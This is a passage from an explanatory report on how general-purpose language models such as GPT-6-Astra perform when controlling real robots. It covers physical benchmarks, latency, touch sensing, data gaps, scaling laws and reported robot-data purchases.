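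Some evidence suggests that Astra was not trained heavily on robot recordings. Such recordings often include joint angles, yet Astra did worse with joint angles than with gripper positions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, when a tube in one gripper blocked the camera's view of a rack, Astra moved the other arm so that its wrist camera could see the rack. Human operators usually watch the scene directly and seldom move a camera to get a better view, so recordings contain few examples to copy. Other companies' models have improved too. Fan said in October that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was slightly stronger than Astra in his team's framework. None of this rules out training on some robot data, and many recordings do use gripper positions. But better vision, coding and recovery from mistakes are probably enough to explain most of the jump.

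If general abilities caused the improvement, each new language model should make robots better without extra work by robot builders. If robot data caused it, further progress will depend on collecting more of that data.

### OpenAI disbands its robotics team

OpenAI has acted on the view that general abilities matter most. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Shao (2026) reported on 13 November that the company had broken up its separate robotics group. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, and the applied and hardware staff moved to Greg Brockman's larger organisation. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because it had so little robot data, and started another in 2024.

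OpenAI told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers had expected to build robot models from work such as Sora, its video generator, which had to represent some aspects of how objects move. Astra and other general models then turned out to be able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

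The decision is some evidence about what OpenAI's researchers believe, and they can see unreleased models. But the company also had financial reasons to simplify. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had already dropped Sora. It hasn't left robotics, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show a humanoid in 2027.

Most roboticists seem to doubt that language models alone will be enough. 虎嗅网 reports one investor's impression that about a third of the people at IROS, a large robotics conference held in late September, thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general and specialised models to divide the work, and the rest thought general models would never really master the physical world. According to O'Shei, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says specialised companies still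 have an advantage because their robots work on factory floors and collect data about those particular sites, which general datasets can't reproduce.

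## What happens when general-purpose models control real robots?

In 2025, language models struggled to direct even a simple robot. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on real-world jobs, connected several models to a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter around an office. The vacuum cleaner had no arm, so the models mainly had to look, plan and decide where to go. On this test, Butter-Bench, the best model scored 40% and people scored 95%.

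By September 2026, a language model could move a robot arm itself. The week after OpenAI released GPT-6-Astra, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at the company, connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. After each painting, Astra reviewed pictures of the result and adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes. According to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), the lines wobbled on the first sheet, but the towers and cables were clear by the fourth. Williams counts five attempts and calls the results astonishingly good. Painting suits a slow model because the paper stays still and the model can start again on a new sheet after a mistake.

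### Eight robots without demonstrations

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the October study that tested Astra on simulated benchmarks, also put it in control of eight physical robots. They were three single arms, two pairs of arms (one with grippers, one with dexterous hands), two wheeled robots with arms, and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

Astra received no demonstrations or notes based on them. People gave it written information such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and on some robots they also suggested where to grip. None of the robots had ready-made commands such as "pick up" or "insert". The team usually limited each attempt to an hour rather than to a number of steps, and a person judged the physical result regardless of what Astra reported.

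| Task | Successes | True success rates that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 76% to nearly 100% |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 | 10% to 90% |
| Navigation and search, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | 22% to 58% |
| Inserting a plug, on three arms | 0 of 11 | 0% to 24% |

The ranges are wide because the team made so few attempts. If Astra's true chance of inserting a plug were *p*, its chance of failing 11 times in a row would be (1 − *p*)<sup>11</sup>. A robot that could insert the plug one time in ten would therefore have a 31% chance of failing every time. That chance falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 24%. The other ranges use the same 5% cut-off at each end.

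The team could see what was going wrong with the plugs, though, so bad luck probably isn't the main explanation. On one arm, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would let it reach the socket properly. On another, the pins were barely visible on camera, and the arm couldn't bend into positions that gave a better view. In one attempt, Astra detected that each push was moving the plug less than the one before, so it backed off by 2.2 millimetres and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion. The attempt failed, but a person could have taken over from there.

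Astra did much better with rigid objects. It stacked blocks in all six attempts with one robot arm and nested containers in all three attempts with another. When it knocked the receiving bowl out of place, it corrected the mistake by lifting the container and lining it up again. 虎嗅网 reports a similar contrast between easy and precise tasks, with Astra putting a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeding only twice with a round puzzle.

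The 17 successes in 18 attempts can't include the team's three attempts to grasp a bottle, because two of them failed. Adding them would lower the success rate from 94% to 86%. The pair of arms with grippers succeeded in all 14 attempts at 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt and stacking towel rolls into a pyramid. But the team presents these as demonstrations of what Astra can do, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

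The standard for success also varied. One arm folded clothes in all three attempts, but a smaller, layered bundle counted as folded even if it was wrinkled. A different arm took 196 minutes to fold a single dark-blue cloth. One of the wheeled robots found a washing machine and pressed the right button in both its attempts, which took 41 and 52 minutes. The team counted these as successes, but the machine never started washing. Someone had to press Start soon after the Warm button for it to run, and in one attempt it displayed a fault code.

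The navigation results may understate Astra's ability. It had one camera, no map and no way to detect collisions, and the robot estimated its position from the speeds Astra had commanded. But some mistakes look like Astra's own. It sometimes forgot that it had already reached its goal. When told to pass a chair on the left, it kept checking which side it was on and made little progress.

### Hands that needed a script

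Using the pair of arms with dexterous hands, Astra tried three times to pick up a soft toy by writing its own code for the grasp. Each attempt lasted an hour and failed. A fourth attempt also failed, even after a person offered a hint. When a person wrote the grasp instructions, Astra picked up the toy in all three attempts, taking 9 to 26 minutes.

Seven attempts are enough to suggest a real effect. If the human-written instructions had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three successes were exactly the three attempts with instructions.

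A simple gripper only opens and closes, but a hand has many joints that must move together around the object. The person who wrote the script had worked out that coordination, leaving Astra to decide where to put the hand and when to close it. Scripts helped less with the bottle, where Astra succeeded only once, near the end of its time and after a person had given it feedback. On the humanoid, the team avoided the problem of coordinating joints by letting Astra only open or close each hand.

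"Zero-shot" covers quite different amounts of human help. Listing a robot's joint limits takes little effort and is useful for every task, while writing a grasp script takes an expert, and the script may work for only a few objects. The team also found that the wording of the instructions mattered. Astra kept trying to pick up a cup by its handle, even when the arm couldn't comfortably reach it, unless the instructions named other places to grip.

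Astra could do some of the preparation itself. Before working with one of the wheeled robots, it read the manufacturer's documentation, queried the sensors and controllers without moving anything, wrote its own guide to the machine, and recorded errors in the documentation. This could save a company a lot of engineering time, though sending commands to a robot's hand is much easier than using it to grasp things.

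### Moving a camera to get a better view

Astra sometimes failed because it couldn't see what it needed to. One task was to put a plastic flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so the wrist camera had no view of the vase's mouth. On a robot with one arm, Astra never got a close view of the opening, and the flower ended up beside the vase.

Controlling a two-armed robot, Astra held a flower with one arm and moved the other until its wrist camera could see the mouth of a vase. It then put the flower in. Moving a camera to see better is called *active vision*. Astra did much the same in simulation when a tube blocked its view of a rack.

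The comparison involves different robots and very few attempts, but the behaviour is interesting because nobody showed it to Astra. In a factory, an engineer could solve the problem more cheaply by mounting another camera above the vase. In a home, the hidden spot might be behind a kettle one minute and inside a cupboard the next, so a robot that finds its own view would be much more useful.

### Ember-0 and other outside tests

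Larger physical tests have begun to appear. Artificial Analysis previewed one in October with robot arms in its own laboratory, a month before its simulated humanoid test. XDOF, which supplies data and equipment to robotics laboratories, runs a test called Ember-0 in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. Six identical workstations can run all 480 attempts in a day, and people label the grasping errors and collisions.

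Astra succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts each, either score would typically vary by no more than about four points by chance, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

The tasks are more varied than stacking blocks. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. In others, it has to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, move a potato crisp without crushing it, or follow an instruction hidden on a red sticky note. The largest gain came in picking up bread with tongs, where successes rose from 3 in 30 attempts to 27 in 30.

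GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt on this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts, which is strong evidence that their true success rate was below about 2%. Cloth and rope change shape with every pull, and the model had to work out each new shape without touch sensors and with waits of many seconds between groups of movements.

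The T-shirt result makes it harder to argue that language models can handle only rigid objects. But a first success can come with many failures, so it doesn't show that they can fold laundry reliably. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra still failed more often than it succeeded.

Other tests give a mixed picture. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place within a day in a ranking based on real SO-101 arms, according to 量子位. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on the physical version of RoboDojo. Each completed task takes about half an hour. Robots' Last Exam opened to the public on 28 November with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」*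 (2026). Those scores are a reason for caution, but a zero doesn't show how close a robot came to completing a task.

### What changed in two months?

The jump on Ember-0 again raises the question of whether language models improve at robotics because they improve at everything. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their scores on coding benchmarks. Models that code better usually control robots better, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings. One would expect this when models control robots by writing code.

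The newest models have higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's is 382 points higher, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding ability would suggest. Adding a general measure of intelligence to the comparison hardly changes the result.

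Google's models gained more in coding than the GPT-6 models did, but their robot rating rose less. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 and the robot rating rose by 70 points. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points.

Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, which would explain why two companies' models pulled ahead while Google's did not. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved their models' ability to judge distances in a picture for other reasons, such as to help them use computers, and coding tests would measure little of that improvement. Still, this evidence points more towards special training than the results for the first Astra did. If Playground is right, later models may not improve as quickly unless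 their makers keep working on robotics.

### Another try is no longer free

In simulation, Astra gained a lot from extra steps in which to correct its mistakes. This is harder on physical robots, because many arms stop to avoid damage when a gripper presses too hard on a table or a plug hits the edge of a socket. Such stops happened while Astra was folding thin cloth and inserting plugs, and they usually ended the attempt because Astra couldn't restart the arm. After one driver reported a collision, Astra declared that the task had failed.

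Overheating motors also interrupted some attempts. One of the dexterous hands strained against its load during repeated grasps until it reached 62 °C, a limit Astra had set for itself, and the attempt had to pause. A wheeled robot's torso overheated in both runs of a task that involved putting four flowers in a basket, after it had placed none in one run and one in the other. The team blames the hardware, and a better-cooled robot might have finished. But Astra had no direct measure of how much its commands strained the motors, so it couldn't easily have moved more gently.

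Robots also can't undo some of their mistakes. In the humanoid's one failed attempt to pick up a toy, the toy fell off the table to a place the robot couldn't reach because the team had locked its legs and waist. A simulator can reset the toy for the next attempt, but in a home a person would have to pick it up.

### How slow is too slow?

The language models that Berman and colleagues tested issued 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, so the models were 200 to 400 times too slow.

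Some simple physics shows why the gap matters. Imagine a humanoid whose centre of mass is 70 centimetres above its ankles. If nothing corrects it, a small lean grows like that of a falling broomstick:

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × *e*<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>, where *T* = √(height ÷ *g*).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, so *T* is about 0.27 seconds. At 83 commands a second, the lean grows by less than 5% before the next command, which is easy to correct. In the 2.5 seconds a fast language model takes, it grows more than 10,000-fold, enough to turn a lean of a hundredth of a degree, too small to see, into a fall.

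An arm bolted to a table won't fall over, so for many tasks slowness only delays it. The delay can still be long. The humanoid in the October study took 74 and 88 minutes in its two successful attempts to pick up a toy and drop it back on the table. Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, which in the shorter run means roughly 67 minutes of thinking and 7 of movement. If Astra thought ten times faster, that run would take about 14 minutes. Even with an instant model, it would take about seven, because the robot also moves slowly.

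Factories often have much less time. According to 虎嗅网, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to make one decision, while a loading station on a BMW production line works to a 37-second cycle. Two decisions would take slightly longer than the whole cycle. Speed is improving. On Ember-0, the average wait for a prediction fell from 15 seconds with Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra, which also scored higher.

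### An apartment that doesn't pause

The October team built its simulated apartment to find out how slow thinking affects a robot in a home. The clock keeps running while Astra thinks, and the robot continues its last command in the meantime. Astra loses time only to its own thinking and tool use, not to the computer's delays in drawing the scene.

Existing benchmarks can miss the consequences of a robot's actions. In a bacon-cooking task from the BEHAVIOR household benchmark, the software counts bacon as cooked once its highest temperature has passed a threshold. A robot can therefore pass the task even if it burns the bacon and leaves the stove on. To catch such mistakes, a test has to cover the whole run and continue for a while after the robot reports that it has finished.

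Some of the failures in the apartment, such as leaving the refrigerator open, came more from poor attention than from delay. While tidying a desk, Astra focused on the book in its gripper as its arm knocked other things to the floor and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place. A faster model would have made the same mistakes unless it also paid more attention to the rest of its arm.

Delay made other mistakes worse. At the kitchen sink, Astra kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn. The drain was closed, so the sink overflowed onto the floor. In a simulator that pauses, the sink would have filled only while the robot was moving, and Astra would have had far more chances to work out the handle. The team warns that a glitch in how simulated surfaces touch can make a competent robot appear to fail. But Astra also repeated an unsuccessful motion when it couldn't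 get past the refrigerator door, so the failure at the tap was probably not just a fault in the simulation.

Faster thinking would only partly solve the problem that charred the egg. The burner stayed on for roughly 90 seconds after the egg had set, and deciding to turn it off took only eight of those seconds, so an instant decision would have saved less than a tenth of the delay. The egg also kept cooking from the heat left in the pan. A person who knows that it takes a minute and a half to reach the knob would start before the egg is ready. To do the same, a robot has to predict both how the egg will cook and how long its own actions will take.

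### A slow planner over fast controllers

Splitting control into slow and fast layers, as Figure does, partly solves the speed problem. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested this on the humanoid, with Astra as the planner. For walking, Astra could command a turn, a short walk at 15 centimetres a second, or a stop. The manufacturer's controller moved the legs and kept the robot upright.

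The robot walked up to a table and stopped without touching it in all three attempts. In one of them, Astra looked at a new picture after each step and shortened its walking commands as the robot approached, from 0.8 seconds (about 12 centimetres) to 0.15 seconds (about 2 centimetres). The walk took nearly 13 minutes. Such a slow walk would have been impossible if Astra had been controlling the legs directly, but the controller could keep the robot standing for as long as Astra took to choose the next command.

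Frequent checking can also make up for poor movement. In one successful attempt to pick up a toy, Astra requested 32 pictures, and none of the 26 arm movements properly reached its target. The arm stopped short or ran out of time, and its joints were typically about four degrees off.

This arrangement works well when the robot can wait safely, as it can when standing in front of a table or holding a toy. It can't wait safely while holding a pan over a flame, because a balance controller won't turn down the heat. A planner could handle some of these cases by giving instructions in advance, such as a short program that turns off the burner when a camera detects that the egg has set. The program could run many times a second while the language model worked on another task. But a person or model would have to predict the danger first, and Astra didn't predict that the sink would overflow.

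Physical contact is harder to delegate to a separate controller. When a plug catches on the edge of a socket, the arm has to adjust within a fraction of a second, while it is still pushing. Astra sees the result only afterwards, and a standard controller stops when it detects too much force. A policy trained on demonstrations could make the adjustment, but someone would have to collect those demonstrations for each new task. A reasoning robot is supposed to make that preparation unnecessary.

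Fast controllers also can't correct a bad plan. Berman and colleagues gave language models a trained walking policy for a four-legged robot, so the models only had to steer. On 11 tasks, such as getting through a maze or finding the way back to the start, the best model scored 54 out of 100. On a task with invisible walls between the robot and its goal, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3%, down from 15% for its predecessor. The models had particular trouble remembering a place's layout and working out where they were in it.

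A second model that checks the work may help with such mistakes. In simulation, the October team added one that judged whether each action had worked and suggested whether to continue, adjust or retry. The success rate rose by about nine percentage points, with only 7% more computing. The team hasn't reported trying this on its physical robots. It also hasn't combined walking and handling on the real humanoid, which kept its legs locked whenever it used its hands.

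## Are data and touch harder obstacles than reasoning?

On physical robots, GPT-6-Astra could put a block into a bowl almost every time but never managed to insert a plug. Better reasoning might close that gap, but some roboticists think robots mainly lack recordings of physical work to learn from and hands that can feel. Gill Pratt, who now runs the Toyota Research Institute, counts both reasoning and data among the remaining limits, according to TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*. The evidence from 2026 suggests that good vision and planning help a lot when a robot only has to move solid objects around, but that data and touch matter more when success depends on how hard the robot pushes.

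### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She then tries again with anaesthetised fingertips and takes about four times as long. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns the match around.

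In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks uses this experiment to argue against Figure's and Tesla's plans to train humanoids largely on video of people working. A video records where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object has begun to slip. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to stretching, and some to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slide.

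Learning from huge amounts of raw data has beaten careful engineering in speech, vision and language, but Brooks argues that the data was never really raw. Engineers cut speech into short overlapping pieces and split it by frequency, built image networks to recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture, and divided text into tokens. They could do this because people had already learned to record speech, pictures and writing well enough for someone far away to understand them. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of it a robot needs.

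The match experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems. The woman had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life, whereas a robot could learn to use cameras from the start. She also managed to light the match. One reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He also acknowledges that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that everyone had expected them to need.

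Brooks told another reader that current methods could not learn these tasks at all, however slowly the robot worked. Some later results count against that. Recordings of human activity made Figure's robots far more successful in unfamiliar homes, and Astra's successor tied a knot and picked up bread with tongs without touch sensors. But the tasks in these results are easier than the ones Brooks has in mind, such as two he borrows from his colleague Benjie Holson: hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

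### Why Brooks stays three metres away

Brooks also describes a safety problem that better reasoning wouldn't remove. Today's humanoids balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. If a robot falls anyway, the motors' energy goes into fast-moving metal limbs.

Size makes this much worse. A robot scaled up by a factor *s* in every direction has *s*³ times the mass. At one and a half times the height it has about 3.4 times the mass, and at twice the height, eight times. Brooks concludes that the robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to balance. It also has twice as far to fall, so a fall releases about 16 times as much energy.

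A half-size humanoid that seems harmless is therefore poor evidence that a full-size one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it walks. He has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but that doesn't change the physics. Fences or wheels would solve much of the problem in a factory. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed can't work behind a fence, though it could still have wheels.

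### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, 2025). The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

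Goldberg takes the 100,000 years from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the conversion from text to time. A rough version is easy to reproduce. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three-quarters of a word each, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

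20 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 60 billion minutes, or about 114,000 years.

The result depends heavily on which model robots are supposed to match. Potter puts GPT-3's training data at about 300 billion tokens, or only 1,700 years by the same method. GPT-3 was already useful for some work, so robots might become useful long before they close the whole gap.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate of data collection, but the rate has since risen sharply. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week. That is more than a year's worth (8,760 hours), and more than the entire set Goldberg had described. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years, but the rate was still rising.

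Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and thinks large amounts of data will make them possible. Until then, he advises building robots that do one job well, with conventional engineering where learning isn't yet reliable, and saving the data they produce. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. The 22 years of data far exceed the one year in his calculation, but most of the data comes from sorting packages and would do little to help a robot fry an egg.

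Other roboticists disagree about how much to rely on data. According to The Robot Report, Goldberg's editorial appeared alongside a second article, in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised that debate.

### What each kind of data leaves out

An hour of one kind of robot data can be worth much more than an hour of another.

| Source | What it records | What it usually lacks |
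|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the robot's exact movements | Touch, and the speed of natural human movement |
| Wearable grippers | The view and fine movements of a person doing the task | The limits of the robot's own arms and motors |
| Human video | Objects, hand movements and the order of steps | Forces, touch and motor commands |
| Simulation | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Accurate friction and bending |
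| Robots' own work | What the robot did and what happened next, including mistakes | Tasks the robot can't yet attempt |

Teleoperation data fits the robot best because the robot made the movements, but it is expensive because every hour requires both a machine and an operator. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of their recordings are useful. According to 赵颖's *野村谈人形机器人* (2026), the bank Nomura estimated in July that an hour of teleoperation data costs 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140), compared with 100 to 300 yuan ($14 to $42) for human video or handheld-gripper data.

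Wearable grippers are a compromise. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's "data hands", pincers that people wear as they work to record small movements and what the wearer sees. The company's GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, was first trained on more than half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices and none from robots. Generalist then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task. It averaged 99% reliability on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model without the initial training. Generalist chose the tasks and says that others it tried did not reach 99%. Still, if an hour of robot data is enough to adapt a model trained on human recordings, the robot's body is a smaller obstacle than Goldberg's calculation implies.

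Ordinary video is by far the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but recovering exact finger movements from a flat picture is very hard. Companies now pay people to record better video. Nvidia has a million hours filmed from the wearer's point of view, with continuous tracking of the head and hands, and released 100,000 of them in November. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) says the tracking makes it practical to convert a person's movements into a robot's, but the recordings still lack touch and joint forces. A start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves says its customers include three leading AI laboratories, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

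Plain imitation most needs recordings of robots recovering from mistakes, but these are scarce. Nomura estimates that they make up a low single-digit percentage of all robot data, because few companies collect what their working robots record.

### Why simulation works for walking

A simulated robot can get years of practice in a few hours, and this works very well for controlling legs. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy in simulation on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled physical robots without further training, even after the researchers changed how far some joints could move.

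Walking is relatively easy to simulate. Engineers know the robot's weight and dimensions, and usually only its feet touch anything. They can't know how slippery every floor will be, so they vary the friction during training until the policy copes with a wide range. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can correct its balance on the next step.

Handling objects involves far more contact with things the engineers haven't measured. Goldberg lists small changes in shape, shifting contact between edges and surfaces, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

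When objects touch, a small position error in a simulator can matter. Suppose a plug has touched the edge of a socket, and pushing it one millimetre further takes 50 newtons. If the simulator places the plug a tenth of a millimetre from its true position, the force is wrong by five newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. That position error would be invisible in a typical robot video, but the robot may need a different movement because of it.

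Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a solid block. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers, and the simulator must also calculate where the towel touches itself. Liquid has no fixed shape, and it can split into drops and rejoin.

Simulation has nevertheless taught robots some difficult handling. In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube after training in simulations that varied the physical conditions, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). The variation was easier to cover because a cube is rigid and always the same size. Simulated data can also supplement real data. The Nomura report cites Lightwheel, a company that raised task success from 60% to 85% by adding about ten parts of simulated data to one part of real data.

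Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) suggests another use for simulation. It describes a model that learned only from physical recordings. For some tasks, the model needed only one demonstration from a simulator to perform the task on a real robot. The demonstration only had to show the robot what to do, because the model had already learned about friction from real objects.

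### What scaling laws mean for cost

If robot models improve predictably with more data, companies can estimate how much they need. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports such a relationship, known as a *scaling law*. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings. It trained versions of its model on different amounts of this data, then trained each version further on 16 groups of tasks. More initial data reduced the errors on every group. Generalist describes the relationship as

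*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> ÷ *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *D* is the amount of initial data, *L* is the error in predicting the next movement, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *α* determines how quickly the error falls. Generalist states the formula without giving a value for *α*, which makes the law hard to use outside the company.

The cost depends heavily on the exponent *α*, because halving the error takes 2<sup>1/*α*</sup> times as much data. The table starts from 270,000 hours and assumes a price of $20 an hour, which is within Nomura's range for human video.

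| If *α* is | Data needed to halve the error | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 1.1 million | $22 million |
| 0.3 | 10 times as much | 2.7 million | $54 million |
| 0.2 | 32 times as much | 8.6 million | $173 million |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 276 million | $5.5 billion |

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.095 for language, close to the value in the bottom row, though errors in predicting words and movements aren't directly comparable. Halving the error a second time would multiply the data needed by the same factor. If *α* is 0.2, the first halving costs $173 million and the second brings the total to about $5.5 billion. Under a power law, anyone who can keep multiplying the budget can therefore expect steady improvement.

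Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to whether a robot completes its task. A small reduction in error can matter a lot if it brings the gripper close enough to grasp the egg, but very little if the gripper still misses. But Generalist found that more initial data raised success rates on physical robots, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were judging.

The law also assumes that new data resembles the old in quality and variety, both of which Generalist found mattered more than volume. Ten thousand more hours of people clearing the same few tables would add much less than the law predicts. Model size matters too. Generalist's one-billion-parameter model stopped improving early, while its six- and seven-billion-parameter models kept improving with more data.

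Robot models have so far kept improving with more data. Dyna Robotics increased the data for its Dyna-2 model in steps from 1,000 hours to a million, and the model's predictions kept improving, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI把AI推向物理世界* (2026). That article promotes Maxinsights, the company that sold Dyna much of the data, but Generalist reports the same trend for its GEN-1.5 model, which was still improving after more than eight months of training. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and handling zippers, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Five minutes of data per task and a very small amount of further training raised this to 83%.

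Better methods can also get more out of the same amount of data. Generalist had less than twice as much data for GEN-1 as it first reported for GEN-0. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the data would cut the prediction error by only 13%, which seems too little to explain a rise in success from 64% to 99%. The company also credits new algorithms and practice on the robots.

### Did OpenAI buy ten million hours?

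If OpenAI trained Astra on a huge amount of robot data, Astra's success is evidence that data matters as well as general reasoning. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites a Nomura report, which found that OpenAI bought about ten million hours of data on physical tasks between September 2025 and August or September 2026, supposedly about 70% of the American supply. The article includes no confirmation from OpenAI.

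Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, or just over 1% of Goldberg's gap.

| Data | Hours | Years | Share of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's calculation | about 9,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 0.03% |
| Nvidia's human recordings, November 2026 | 1 million | 114 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's reported purchases | 10 million | 1,140 | 1.1% |
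| Goldberg's target | 876 million | 100,000 | 100% |

The amount of data would have to double about six and a half times to grow from OpenAI's reported total to Goldberg's target, which would take six or seven years if it doubled every year. But Goldberg was counting hours of video combined with robot movements, whereas much of the newer data shows people.

There are reasons to doubt the figure of ten million hours. Maxinsights, described as the largest supplier of first-person data, had delivered just over two million hours to all its customers combined by September. OpenAI alone would have needed about five times that amount. 定焦One itself says the whole industry has only on the order of a million hours of cleaned, usable data. That could be consistent with the ten million figure if OpenAI bought mostly raw video.

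Somebody may also have confused this figure with another. In Nomura's July report, "ten million hours" is the amount of data the industry would need each year if it sold about 100,000 humanoids annually. The match could be a coincidence, but it is another reason for caution.

It is much more likely that OpenAI bought *some* robot data. *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (胡, 2026) reports that several people in the industry said OpenAI spent heavily on data, including robot data, before releasing Astra. OpenAI could also have afforded ten million hours, which would have cost roughly $140 million to $420 million at Nomura's prices for human video. That is small compared with the company's reported quarterly loss. 定焦One goes further and says the purchases gave Astra its ability to control robots, but offers no experiment to support this. Only OpenAI could test the claim properly, by training a similar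 model without the data.

### Can general training replace robot data?

Goldberg's comparison counts only robot data and leaves out how much a robot controlled by a general-purpose model already knows. Such a robot can recognise an egg, knows that eggs break, and can work out that it must open the refrigerator before reaching inside. If this knowledge transfers to movement, the robot needs far less than 100,000 years of its own experience. Shao reported that OpenAI broke up its robotics team, which suggests that the company agrees.

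The results from 2026 support much of this argument. Astra controlled robot arms without demonstrations, and if OpenAI used the purchased data, it would not have come from most of the robots in those tests. Nobody knows how much physical data a model needs once it has learned everything else, but it could easily be a hundredth or a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

The argument for transfer is less convincing for information that text and pictures don't contain. Wang Hao, chief technology officer of the Chinese company X Square Robot, told 胡 that robot models need data on force, touch and rotation that neither vision nor language can describe. His company sells specialised robot models, so he would benefit if general ones fell short. But Rus makes much the same point with the example of bumping into a refrigerator.

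### Moravec's paradox after Astra

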